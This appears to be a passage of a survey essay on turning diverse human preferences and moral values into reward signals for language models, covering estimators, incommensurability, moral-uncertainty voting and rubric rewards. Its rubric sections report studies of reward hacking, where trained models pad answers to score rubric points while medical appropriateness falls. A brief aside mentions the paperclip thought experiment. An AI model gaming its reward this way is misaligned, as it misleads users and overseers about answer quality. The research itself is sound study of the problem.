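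### Changing the loss

Assuming more about how people differ can give better results. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) starts from a flaw in standard fitting, which is that the surest raters get the least weight. It shows that when rewards are linear and feature differences are normally distributed, each rater's weight is the average variance of that rater's choices. The variance is 0.25 for a coin toss and about 0.01 for a choice the rater makes 99% of the time.

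In their example, 70% of users prefer answer X to answer Y by 1 unit of utility, and 30% prefer Y by some larger amount M. Each user picks their preferred answer with probability σ(utility gap), where σ is the logistic function. X therefore wins at least 51% of comparisons and gets the higher reward, however large M is.

The *sign estimator* replaces the Bradley–Terry loss with a count of the comparisons that the reward orders differently from the raters, ignoring the size of the reward gaps. Aouad and colleagues prove that it recovers the ordering of average utility if differences between people are symmetric, meaning that for everyone who values an answer more than average, someone else values it less by the same amount.

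The reason is simple. Let t be the average utility gap between two answers, and let e be a rater's deviation from it. The share of raters who choose the first answer is the average of σ(t + e). If t is zero, the deviations e and −e cancel, because σ(e) + σ(−e) = 1, and the share is exactly one half. The share rises with t, so a majority always prefers the answer with the higher average utility. (It follows that a symmetric population can't produce a Condorcet cycle.)

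To test the sign estimator, the team had GPT-4o-mini simulate 200 real survey respondents, based on each person's answers to about 500 questions, and choose between chatbot answers. They fitted a linear utility to each simulated person and treated the average as the truth. With 200,000 training comparisons, the standard method's reward was 63 degrees away from that average, and the sign estimator's was 41 degrees away. The sign estimator put about 8% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 12 or 13% for the standard method. It also beat a method that sorts raters into two, three or five groups, even though that method was given information about which choices came from the same person.

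The simulated people weren't perfectly symmetric, so the method seems to tolerate some asymmetry. But the questions came from a dataset about helpfulness, where a small group with far more at stake than others is probably rare. On moral questions, such groups are the main reason to care about intensity, and the method's symmetry assumption rules them out. In the team's example with X and Y, a majority chooses X, so the sign estimator would too.

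The loss is also harder to minimise because it counts mistakes, and a count has no useful slope, so the team trains on a smooth approximation. The theoretical error shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes about eight times as much data.

### Asking each rater for more

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, ask what a developer can learn from one or two comparisons per rater. They make three main assumptions:

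- A rater's utility for an answer is θ · x, where x is the answer's list of features and θ is the rater's weights.
- Every rater's θ has length 1.
- For any direction in feature space, the developer can find two answers that differ in that direction.

One comparison per rater is then enough to find the answer with the highest average utility. If a single rater judged pairs in every direction, the average of the preferred directions would point along that rater's θ. Pooling one judgment from each of many raters gives the average θ in the same way. This is consistent with the bound on distortion, because giving every θ the same length excludes the raters in that example who hardly cared about anything.

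One comparison per rater can't show how strongly raters disagree. Suppose half the raters in one town strongly prefer short answers and half strongly prefer long ones, while raters in another town don't care about length and choose at random. A question about length splits both towns 50 to 50. Asking each rater two such questions distinguishes the towns, because raters in the divided town choose the same way both times, while raters in the indifferent town do so only half the time.

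Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per rater identify the entire distribution of θ. A single graded question, such as whether the rater *strongly* prefers one answer, also identifies it, for almost any definition of "strongly". The developer could then subtract a penalty for inequality, such as a multiple of the standard deviation, from the average utility. InstructGPT's raters ranked up to nine answers to a prompt, so such a pipeline already collects several comparisons from the same rater, but the Bradley–Terry loss treats them as separate.

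Rules that are sensitive to inequality still need a meaningful zero for each person. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, under weak conditions, a population's choices determine the ranking of answers only if the welfare function is affine, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant. That rules out the minimum and the product. Ge and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that utilities follow the formula θ · x, which fixes each rater's zero because it doesn't allow adding a constant to one rater's utilities.

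### Best-of-three questions

Asking raters to pick a favourite from three answers can reveal differences that comparisons of two answers can't. Suppose P, N and D are equally popular on average, so that every pair splits 50 to 50. If people's tastes for the three are unrelated, each is the favourite of a third of raters. If people who like one verdict (P or D) like the other almost as much, because they want a verdict of any kind, N is the favourite of about half, and P and D get a quarter each.

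Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) prove in *Learning Correlated Reward Models* that, when a population's utilities for three or more answers follow a joint normal distribution, infinitely many patterns of correlation between those utilities fit the same pairwise data. If raters instead pick the best of three answers, their choices identify a single pattern, up to an arbitrary zero and unit for the utility scale. The number of questions needed grows roughly with the square of the number of answers.

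The practical gains were small. The best-of-three model correctly predicted 68% of people's choices between types of sushi in the dataset where everyone ranked every item, compared with 66% for a standard model without correlations. On film ratings, the two were about equally accurate. The correlations mattered more for choosing a menu. The standard model's best two-item menu was two kinds of tuna, which appeal to the same people. The best-of-three model paired tuna with sea urchin, which is divisive, and more people found their favourite on the menu. But all the models agreed on the best single item, so best-of-three questions help most when a chatbot can offer several answers.

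### Timing the choice

The time a rater takes may also show how much they care. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the *drift-diffusion model*, a standard account of decisions in psychology. In this model, evidence builds up as a random walk that drifts towards the option the person values more, at a speed v equal to the difference in utility between the two options. The person decides when the walk reaches a boundary at b or −b.

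Without decision times, the model reduces to Bradley–Terry, with a choice probability of σ(2bv). Decision times add information about the size of the gap v when it is so large that raters almost always choose the better option. With b at 1.25, doubling the gap from 1 to 2 raises the chance of choosing the better option only from 92% to 99%, but it cuts the average decision time by 42%.

The team derives a weight for each response time so that the weighted choices average to the population's mean utility gap, however people's utilities are distributed. The method needs only one choice from each anonymous rater, and it can estimate the boundary from the same data. With linear utilities and unlimited data, the distortion falls to 1.

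The team tested the method on 98 people's choices between money now and more money later. With samples of 5,000 choices, its estimate had a cosine similarity (where 1 means the same direction) of about 0.998 to the average of preferences fitted separately for each person. Standard fitting already reached about 0.994, so there was little room for improvement.

The theory requires all raters to have the same boundary, meaning that they are equally cautious. If they aren't, the method can treat a hasty rater as one who cares a great deal. Echenique and colleagues acknowledge that caution may vary between raters and over time, and they discuss adjusting for this and for the time spent taking in the options. The second adjustment would have to be large for chatbot answers, since reading two long answers about a care home could take far longer than choosing between them. Standard preference datasets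 don't record response times, so the method has not yet been tested on chatbot answers.

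## What if moral values share no common scale?

The methods so far assume that each rater has a utility for every answer, and that the task is to find and combine these utilities. But a rater thinking about the care home may be torn between the parent's liberty, the parent's welfare and loyalty to an old promise. If these values share no common scale, the rater may not have a utility for each answer.

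### No common unit, or no ranking

Philosophers use the word "incommensurable" for several different claims. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, recommends keeping two of them apart:

- Two values are *incommensurable* if no unit measures both, so that it makes no sense to call a gain in liberty three times as valuable as a gain in welfare.
- Two options are *incomparable* in some respect if no ranking of them in that respect exists. Neither is better, they aren't equally good, and no other positive relation holds between them.

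Values that share no common scale can sometimes still be compared. Someone can be sure that saving a parent from a fire matters more than letting them choose the curtains, without having a unit that measures both safety and choice.

*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) takes the political philosopher Isaiah Berlin to have argued that fundamental values such as liberty, equality and loyalty often have no common measure, and concludes that no consistent utility function can represent human values completely. But according to Chang, Berlin used "incommensurable" for values that can't all be fully realised together, such as justice and mercy. That kind of conflict doesn't rule out a scalar reward. A family on a fixed budget can't have both the best care and the best holidays, but it may still be able to rank every combination it can afford. The problem for a scalar reward is incomparability,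 where some options can't be ranked against each other, and showing that this occurs needs a separate argument.

### The small-improvement argument

The usual argument starts from a case by the philosopher Joseph Raz, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes. Someone must choose between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist, and neither seems better. Improving the legal career slightly still wouldn't make it seem better than the musical one.

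For the care home, take a rater torn between P (the move is permissible) and D (it is wrong). Let P+ be the same answer as P with a useful link to inspection reports on local homes. The argument has three premises:

1. P is neither better nor worse than D.
2. P+ is better than P.
3. P+ is not better than D.

If P and D were equally good, anything better than P would also be better than D. P+ would then be better than D, which contradicts the third premise. So P and D aren't equally good either, and none of the three usual relations holds between them.

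No scalar reward can reproduce these judgments. The first premise requires P and D to have the same reward, and the second then puts P+ above D. Suppose the rater picks P+ over P 90% of the time and tosses a coin whenever D is one of the options. The best Bradley–Terry fit puts P+ 0.58 above D, and D 0.58 above P. If all three answers start out equally likely and β is 0.1, adding a link to some inspection reports makes the trained policy give P+ more than 300 times as often as D, even though the rater chose between those two at random.

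*Parity, interval value, and choice* argues that giving each answer a range of numbers can't represent such cases either, if one answer counts as better exactly when its whole range lies above the other's. If D is also improved, to D+, the rater may still be unable to rank either version of P against either version of D. Since D+ is then not better than P, its range must start no higher than the top of P's. P+'s range lies wholly above P's, and D's lies wholly below D+'s, so P+'s range lies wholly above D's. The ranges therefore make P+ better than D, even though the rater can't rank them.

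The main reply to the small-improvement argument is that "better than" is vague, in the way that "bald" is. On this view it is neither true nor false that P is better than D, so the first and third premises are too strong. *The small improvement argument* (2008) makes this objection and says that the argument can't distinguish incomparability from vagueness. The philosopher John Broome went further, arguing that vagueness rules out incommensurability. But people have proposed many counterexamples to the principle behind his argument, and *Incommensurability and Vagueness* offers a model that allows both.

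Other critics think that one answer really is better and we just don't know which. Chang accepts that none of the usual three relations holds, but argues that the options may still be comparable through a fourth relation, being *on a par*. In her example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative than the other. She imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly worse than the one before, from Michelangelo down to one who is clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with that last sculptor, and a small improvement in sculpting ability shouldn't make comparison impossible, so Mozart must be comparable with Michelangelo too.

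The dispute over why a rater can't rank two answers matters for reward design. If the rater just doesn't know which answer is better, a correct reward exists and more thought might find it. If "better" is vague, a developer can choose among several acceptable rewards. If the answers are on a par or incomparable, every possible reward misrepresents how some pair of answers compares.

### The reward hypothesis

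Reinforcement learning has its own version of this question. The *reward hypothesis*, due to the computer scientist Richard Sutton, is that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected total of a scalar reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) treats a goal as a set of preferences over lotteries whose outcomes are histories of what an agent observes and does. It proves that a reward depending only on the latest step can represent those preferences if and only if five axioms hold. Four are the expected-utility axioms behind Harsanyi's theorem: independence, continuity and the two parts of consistency, *completeness* (of any two lotteries, one is better or they are equally good) and *transitivity* (preferences don't run in a circle). The fifth, *temporal γ-indifference*, is that putting the same step before two histories multiplies the difference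 in value between them by a factor from 0 to 1 that depends only on that step. This fifth axiom matters little for a chatbot that gets one reward for one finished answer.

Incomparability breaks completeness, since the torn rater doesn't prefer either P or D and doesn't find them equally good. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that a reward can only encode goals that reject both incomparability and incommensurability. The requirement to reject incommensurability seems too strong. A person who has no common unit for liberty and welfare may still be able to rank every lottery. If so, the axioms give each answer a number that reflects how that person would trade one value for the other under risk. The number needn't measure an amount of something that liberty and welfare both contain.

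Giving one value absolute priority violates continuity, which requires some probabilistic mix of a better and a worse option to be exactly as good as one in between. Suppose a chatbot must never lie, whatever the benefit. Let A be an honest and helpful answer, B an honest but useless one, and C a lie that helps enormously. A is better than B, and B is better than C. A mix of A and C with any chance of a lie is worse than B, and a mix with no chance of a lie is just A, which is better than B. No mix is therefore exactly as good as B.

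A limit on risk violates independence. Suppose the goal is to be as helpful as possible while keeping the chance of harm to 10% or less. Policy X has a helpfulness of 5 and a 5% chance of harm, while Y has a helpfulness of 9 and a 15% chance of harm. Only X is within the limit, so it is preferred. If each policy is mixed equally with a harmless refusal worth 0, the chance of harm falls to 2.5% for X's mix and 7.5% for Y's. Both mixes are now within the limit and Y's is more helpful, so the preference reverses. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example.

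### Strict priority as a reward

A developer could still hope to get strict priority from one reward by making the penalty for lying very large. An earlier paper, *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), had shown that some tasks can't be written as a reward at all, and gave efficient algorithms for telling which. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, settled the case of several rewards combined by a rule. They prove that if any scalar reward ranks all policies as the rule does, then a weighted sum of the original rewards also does. (The result is a relative of Harsanyi's theorem.)

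Skalse and Abate show that a single scalar reward can't express strict priority between two values except in degenerate cases, such as when the two rewards always rank policies in the same order. Suppose honesty comes first and helpfulness only breaks ties. If helpfulness has zero weight, it can't break ties, but with any positive weight, a large enough gain in helpfulness outweighs a small enough loss of honesty. A scalar reward generally can't express maximising the minimum of several rewards either.

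The proof concerns the ranking of all policies, and a large penalty can still make the right policy rank first. If helpfulness runs from 0 to 100 and a lie is penalized 101 points, every honest answer scores higher than every lie, so the best policy never lies. But the penalty can put imperfect policies in the wrong order. A policy that lies 1% of the time loses an average of 1.01 points, so it outranks a policy that never lies if its average helpfulness before the penalty is 2 points higher. Skalse and Abate care about the whole ranking because training seldom reaches the best policy.

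Applying strict priority to probabilities is a doubtful goal, because it would require giving up any amount of help to remove a one-in-a-billion chance of a lie. Chang makes the related point that an emergency doctor who works 16 hours a day and then enjoys a good meal hasn't misjudged the value of life, even though working 20 hours would save more lives.

### One reward or several?

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) argues that maximising a reward could produce intelligence and all its associated abilities. It holds that a scalar, or single number, can represent a weighted combination of objectives, and that a method for the general problem of maximising reward will also handle special cases. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proposes *vector rewards*, which keep a separate number for each objective. It replies that scalar reward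 is the special case, because it is a vector with only one entry.

Their mathematical point is that weighted sums can't reach every trade-off. Suppose the answers earn these scores:

| Answer | Liberty | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| P, the move is permissible | 0 | 10 |
| N, both sides | 4 | 4 |
| D, the move is wrong | 10 | 0 |

With weights that add up to 1, N always scores 4, while the better of P and D scores at least 5, so no weighting selects N, even though it may be the best answer for someone who wants both values respected.

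For a chatbot, the developer can easily fix this by rewarding each finished answer with the lower of its two scores, which gives N a 4 and the others 0. The reward is still a scalar. The problem is harder when an agent takes many steps and the objective depends on the running total of each reward, because the best next step may then depend on how much of each the agent has already collected.

Vamplew and colleagues also see practical advantages in having an agent learn about each objective separately. Such an agent can adapt quickly when priorities change, and it can report which trade-off it made when something goes wrong. It can also recognise when it is uncertain about an unfamiliar conflict and ask a person. They consider the single-reward approach dangerous as well as limiting. Silver's team had described how an agent rewarded for collecting round pebbles might learn to use tools and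 persuade people to help. Vamplew's team compares this to the thought experiment in which an AI uses up every available resource to make paperclips.

Several groups have since applied the approach to language models. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, describe one system with 19 objectives, including honesty and safety. Another method trains a separate copy of a model on each objective, then averages the copies' internal weights in proportions the user chooses. But most algorithms in the field are efficient only for a few objectives, and most studies use two to four.

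The standard reply is that an agent has to act, so someone must still combine the numbers or pick a policy by hand, as the 2024 overview acknowledges. Spizzirri argues that such methods only defer the comparison. When the system acts, the choice comes from an implicit weighting, an arbitrary tie-break or a human decision, and asking a human every time is impractical at scale.

That is right about the behaviour, but it doesn't show that the values were comparable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theory of rational choice that requires only that no alternative be better than the chosen option. A model can therefore answer P without implying that welfare outweighs liberty. Over thousands of conversations, though, its answers will determine how often welfare is put ahead of liberty, and it is better for someone to decide that openly.

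Choosing freely between unranked options can also leave an agent with a worse option than it started with. An agent might swap P+ for D, since D is no worse, and later swap D for P. Each swap looks permissible, yet the agent ends up with P when it could have kept P+. Philosophers have suggested that making a choice should commit the chooser to it, which for a model could mean following a fixed policy for answering such questions.

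Some conflicts may also disappear once people clarify what they value. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, describe an arborist and a baker who fight over a rare orange until they realise that one wants the seeds and the other the rind. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, an agent can expect to gain by refining its values before it maximises anything. In the care home case, a parent's "liberty" might mean keeping a dog and a front-door key, which some homes allow, but there is no such solution if the parent refuses to leave home.

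### Uncertainty between moral theories

The same problem of scale arises when a developer is unsure which moral theory is right. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) gives each theory a *credence*, the degree of belief that it is correct. The obvious method is to multiply each theory's scores by its credence and add the results.

Their test case is the trolley problem. A runaway trolley will hit several people unless the agent diverts it onto a track where it will hit one. Utilitarianism, as they model it, counts everyone harmed. Deontology, which judges actions by rules, here counts only harm that the agent causes. With five people on the main track and a credence of 50% in each theory, the scores are:

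| | Divert | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −5 |
| Deontology | −1 | 0 |
| Average | **−1** | −2.5 |
| Deontology, multiplied by 10 | −10 | 0 |
| Average after multiplying | −5.5 | **−2.5** |

Multiplying deontology's scores by ten can change what the agent does, even though deontology still recommends the same actions. The theories don't share a unit, so nobody can say which scale is correct, and a theory can gain influence just by being assigned larger numbers. Ecoffet and Lehman propose *proportional say*, the principle that a theory's influence should depend on its credence and not on its scale. They developed two voting methods that apply it.

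In *Nash voting*, a separate network represents each theory and has a fixed budget of votes to use over a series of decisions. At each step, the networks cast votes for or against each action. The agent weights the votes by the theories' credences and takes the action with the highest total. The networks are trained against each other, each to get the best outcome by its theory's standards. Since the budgets are equal, the scale of a theory's scores gives it no advantage.

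In simulations on a small grid, Nash voting often ignored the stakes. When there was only one decision, each network used its whole voting budget on it, so the theory with the higher credence won however many people were on the track. Nash voting did better with two trolley problems in a row, because a network could save votes for the one that mattered more. In another test, the agent could push a large man onto the track (best for utilitarianism), do nothing (best for deontology) or divert the trolley towards two people (second best for both). Under Nash voting, it almost never chose the compromise of diverting the trolley. Training was also often unstable.

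*Variance voting* removes strategic voting by computing the votes directly from the scores. For each theory, it subtracts the average score of the available actions from each action's score, then divides by the theory's typical spread of scores across the situations the agent meets. It weights the results by credence and adds them up. This method responded to the stakes and found the compromise.

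Suppose the number of people on the main track is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 10, and diverting the trolley is the agent's only decision. Utilitarianism's typical spread is then about 2.6. Deontology's is 0.5, or 5 if its values are multiplied by ten. Dividing deontology's gap between the two actions by its spread gives 2 in both cases, so the scale no longer matters. If the agent gives both theories equal credence, it diverts the trolley when at least seven people are on the track. But if the number could be anything up to 100, it would divert only for at least 59. The agent's choice therefore depends on which dilemmas it expects to face instead of on an arbitrary scale.

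The outcome of variance voting also depends on which actions are available. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action that scored −300 for utilitarianism and −10 for deontology. Although neither theory would ever recommend it, adding it switched many decisions from diverting to doing nothing. By the same arithmetic, it raises the threshold for diverting from seven people to 33, because most of utilitarianism's voting power now goes to opposing doomsday. Variance voting therefore violates the independence condition in Arrow's theorem. It respects unanimity, so the theorem implies that it must violate another condition. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect that Nash voting satisfies independence and violates unanimity, but they offer no proof.

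How finely someone divides the theories can also change the result. Suppose each theory's voting budget equals its credence, and casting v votes uses v² of that budget. With credences of 60% and 40%, utilitarianism gets √0.6 = 0.77 votes and beats deontology's 0.63. If deontology is then split into two variants with 20% each, they get 0.45 votes each and win with a combined 0.89, although nobody's moral beliefs have changed. Ecoffet and Lehman avoid this by giving every theory an equal budget and multiplying its votes by its credence.

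Another option is to draw one theory at random, with probability equal to its credence, and follow it. This requires no common scale, but a theory with a credence of 0.1% that favoured a catastrophe would have a 63% chance of being chosen at least once in 1,000 draws.

The simulations used two theories with hand-written scores, and Ecoffet and Lehman trained each variant only once. The results illustrate the trade-offs but don't show how either method would work in a language model. The 2024 overview describes later work on vector rewards that avoids the problem of scale by maximising the product of the objectives' scores. But a product needs a meaningful zero, which moral theories don't supply. If each theory's worst option counts as zero, diverting the trolley and doing nothing both get a product of 0.

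## How does a rubric trade one value against another?

A rubric puts different values on one scale by giving each criterion a weight, whether or not the values shared a scale beforehand. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give the usual formula:

reward = Σ wⱼ · cⱼ / Σ wⱼ, summed over all criteria j

Here wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the judge model marks the answer as meeting it and 0 if not. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1.

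Suppose the user asking about the care home mentions that the parent hit their head in a fall last night and has seemed confused since. The rubric gives a weight of 5 to telling the user to get urgent medical help and a weight of 2 to each of four minor points: the cost, a trial stay, inspection reports and visiting hours. An answer that covers all four minor points but ignores the head injury scores 8/13, or 0.62. An answer that tells the user to get urgent help and covers one minor point scores 7/13, or 0.54. Training favours the first answer, even though the rubric's author gave urgent help more than twice the weight of any other point.

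The criteria *compensate* for one another, at a rate of two and a half minor points per emergency. To prevent this, the emergency's weight would have to exceed the weight of everything else combined, which is 8 here and would be 60 with thirty minor points. (Even then, as with the penalty for lying in the previous section, a policy could accept a small chance of missing an emergency in return for more minor points.)

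Weights in practice are much less steep than that. Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each question and label them by importance. Essential criteria counted 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and avoiding common pitfalls 0.9. Two important criteria or four optional ones therefore outweigh one essential criterion.

### What training does with a weighted sum

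Rubric rewards improve scores on standard benchmarks. Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 20,000 medical or 20,000 science questions. They tested the medical version on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with grading criteria written by doctors. The best rubric method scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than training on a judge's overall rating without a rubric. The gain on multiple-choice science questions was 7%.

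But HealthBench also adds up criteria, so a model can make up for failing some by meeting others. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested for this by grading the same model in two ways. *Coverage* was its score on HealthBench's case-specific criteria. *Appropriateness* was its score on a separate set that doctors had agreed on and training never used, with criteria such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

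Training on a weighted sum raised the small model Qwen3-4B's coverage score from 26.6 to 32.1, lowered its appropriateness score from 54.1 to 26.0, and made its answers four times as long. It replied to the message "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for the case, one of which was not to bury the referral in verbose text. Two judge models given no rubric preferred the untrained model's medical answers in 66% and 94% of pairs.

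The team could see the problem in the reward before any training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without analysing it added 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9, about as much as paraphrasing an answer changed it. The points for a criterion don't depend on how hard it is to meet. A small model can always add a reminder to drink water, but it can't reliably do the clinical reasoning needed to decide whether a patient needs an ambulance.

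Appropriateness fell most in medicine, by 28.9 points (on a slightly different set of prompts), compared with 11.2 in science and 7.1 in general dialogue. It rose by 16.0 in creative and other writing, for reasons the team couldn't establish.

### Vetoes and all-or-nothing groups

The most direct remedy is a veto. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) computes the weighted sum, then sets the reward to zero if the answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. If the rubric marks the emergency as essential, the reward for the answer that ignores the head injury drops from 0.62 to 0, while the reward for the other answer stays at 0.54.

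Vetoes are sensitive to mistakes by the judge. If a judge wrongly fails a criterion 5% of the time and a rubric has five essential criteria, about 23% of perfect answers score zero. Vetoes can also remove the training signal. Training compares several answers to the same prompt, and if all of them miss the emergency, they all score zero and the scores don't show which was closest.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes a milder version. A language model sorts each rubric's criteria into two to five groups, and a group earns its weight only if the answer meets everything in it. If criteria hold independently, then

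gain from making a criterion certain to hold = group's share of the total weight × chance that the rest of the group holds × chance that the criterion fails now

The emergency and two of the minor points could form one group with a total weight of 9. Suppose a model spots the emergency 10% of the time, makes one of those minor points half the time, and never makes the other. If it learned to make that last point every time, it would gain 9/13 × 0.1 × 0.5, or about 0.03, compared with 2/13, or about 0.15, under the weighted sum. Each group's description also ends with a *failure clause*, such as one that voids the group if the answer delays urgent care.

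The team compared these rewards on medical questions:

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum with a tighter length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall verdict | 36.7 | 34.9 |
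| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Changing the weights and shortening the answers barely helped. Changing how the judge combined the criteria, with their wording unchanged, recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. This is good evidence that adding up the criteria scores causes some of the loss. But every trained model in the table remains far below the untrained one on appropriateness. The groups' scores are still added together, so a model can raise its total by padding an answer to cover another whole group of criteria.

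Partial credit within groups did about as well (36.3) as all-or-nothing scoring, so the results don't show that scoring has to be all-or-nothing. Putting every criterion into one group matched the best appropriateness score, but all the answers to a prompt then got the same reward in about two-thirds of cases. In science, regrouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 when the team also rewrote them.

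### Letting one criterion depend on another

Some criteria only make sense if others hold. An answer shouldn't get much credit for using evidence well if its facts are wrong, and a penalty for leaving out a medical caveat should apply only if the answer gives medical advice. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, draw these links as a graph and reduce a criterion's score when something it depends on is in doubt:

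adjusted score = judge's score × (q + (1 − q) · λ), with one such factor for each link

Here q is the estimated chance that the earlier condition holds, and λ is the share of credit kept if it doesn't. In this scheme, λ is 0.6 for weak prerequisites, 0.2 for strong ones and 0 for conditions that decide whether a criterion applies. Suppose the judge gives an answer 0.9 for its use of evidence but 0.3 for factual accuracy. If accuracy is a strong prerequisite for the evidence criterion, the evidence score becomes 0.9 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2), or about 0.40. It would stay at 0.9 under a plain sum and fall to 0 under a strict veto.

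Averaged over three benchmarks in medicine, writing and law, Qwen2.5-7B scored 66.4 after training on a plain sum, 64.0 with strict gating and 72.6 with the soft version. A second model gave the same order. Strict gating did worse than ignoring the links altogether, probably because it turns a judge's small errors into large ones. (These benchmarks score answers by rubric too, so the gain may partly be in coverage.)

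Links also don't stop points on one criterion from making up for failure on an unrelated one. A care home's visiting hours don't depend on whether the parent needs a hospital, so the answer that ignores the head injury would still score 8/13 unless somebody chose to link those two criteria.

### Equal weights don't give equal influence

Giving all criteria the same weight doesn't make a rubric neutral if the judge reacts more strongly to some criteria than to others. Many pipelines use graded scores, based on how much more probable "yes" is than "no" as the judge's answer. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, define a criterion's *reward gain* as its average score among answers that truly meet it minus its average score among answers that don't. The criterion's real influence is its weight multiplied by its gain.

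For example, the criterion "mentions the cost" is easy to check and might have a gain of 30, while the vaguer "treats the parent with dignity" might have a gain of 10. With equal weights, cost counts three times as much as dignity. Fan and colleagues name ambiguity as one source of such differences in gain, which suggests that moral criteria will often lose influence to practical ones. When the small model Mistral-7B was the judge, gains averaged 22, with a standard deviation of about 9.

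The difference in reward between two answers is the exact sum of three parts: what the difference would be if all gains were equal, the effect of unequal gains, and noise. The reward ranked the pair correctly 99.00% of the time when the second part favoured the answer that met more criteria, and 86.44% of the time when that part favoured the other answer.

Rescaling every criterion to the same gain reduced the share of answer sets ranked entirely correctly from 75.30% to 70.26%, even with correct labels to calibrate it. Rescaling also magnifies the noise in criteria with small gains, because it divides by the gain. Fan and colleagues instead cap how far any single criterion can separate two answers, which gave the best rankings of the methods they compared. However, they measure correctness by the number of criteria met, so the experiment can't show whether cost and dignity *should* count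 equally.

There is evidence that the choice of formula hardly matters. Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, kept the criteria and the judge's verdicts fixed and changed only how they combined them. They then checked how often the total favoured the better of two answers:

| Way of combining the verdicts | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 73.20% | 73.00% |
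| Sum within a hierarchy | 72.60% | 71.33% |
| Weighted sum, adjusted weights | 72.20% | 73.27% |
| Hierarchy, adjusted weights | 72.53% | 71.33% |

Neither the hierarchy nor the new weights brought a consistent gain, and Qian and colleagues conclude that the design of the criteria matters more. New weights didn't help in the medical experiment either. But all four methods are sums, so the comparison provides little evidence about vetoes or all-or-nothing groups. It also used existing answers. Training makes a model produce whatever the formula scores too highly, so a flaw that affects few existing answers can affect most answers later.

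### When the judge is too generous

All these formulas assume that the judge gets each verdict right. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models with a weak judge and with a strong one. At regular intervals, they counted how many of the training judge's newly credited criteria were rejected by all three stronger models.

With the weak judge, the share of credits that were rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't trend upwards. In a third of all wrong credits, the criterion required two things and the answer contained only one. All-or-nothing groups combine several requirements into one, which gives the judge more chances to make this mistake.

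Training with a stronger judge didn't solve the whole problem. Judges that used the rubric still preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to failures that the rubrics didn't mention, whereas *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to adding up the criterion scores. The explanations are compatible, since no criterion forbade padding and the summed score rewarded it.

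### Three authors and one refusal

So far each rubric has had one set of verdicts. Suppose three people write a rubric together and agree that a chatbot should refuse a request exactly when it is dangerous and has no legitimate use. They judge one request as follows:

| | Dangerous? | No legitimate use? | Refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Author 2 | yes | no | no |
| Author 3 | no | yes | no |
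| Majority | yes | yes | **no** |

Each author is consistent, yet the majority accepts both conditions for refusing and rejects the refusal. Legal scholars first noticed this pattern in courts with several judges. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call the general problem the *discursive dilemma*.

They prove that it isn't peculiar to majority voting. Consider any method that turns individual yes-or-no judgments on connected questions into collective ones, and require that

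- it accepts every combination of individually consistent judgments (*universal domain*),
- it treats all people alike (*anonymity*),
- it treats all propositions alike, so that the collective judgment on each depends only on who accepts it, and in the same way for each (*systematicity*), and
- its output is always complete, consistent and closed under logic, meaning that it includes whatever follows from what it accepts.

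No method meets all four requirements. The table is enough to prove this for three people. Two people accept "dangerous", two accept "no legitimate use", and two accept "not both". Anonymity and systematicity require the method to accept all three propositions or none. Accepting all three is a contradiction. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept the opposite of "not both", which is "both". But "both" implies "dangerous", which the method has rejected.

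A developer therefore has to give something up. Scoring by criterion, where people vote on each condition and the formula determines the decision, leads to a refusal here. The reasons fit the decision, but the method doesn't treat all propositions alike, because the conditions take priority over the conclusion. Scoring by verdict, where people vote only on whether to refuse, leads to an answer. That is what most people want done, but no consistent set of majority reasons supports it.

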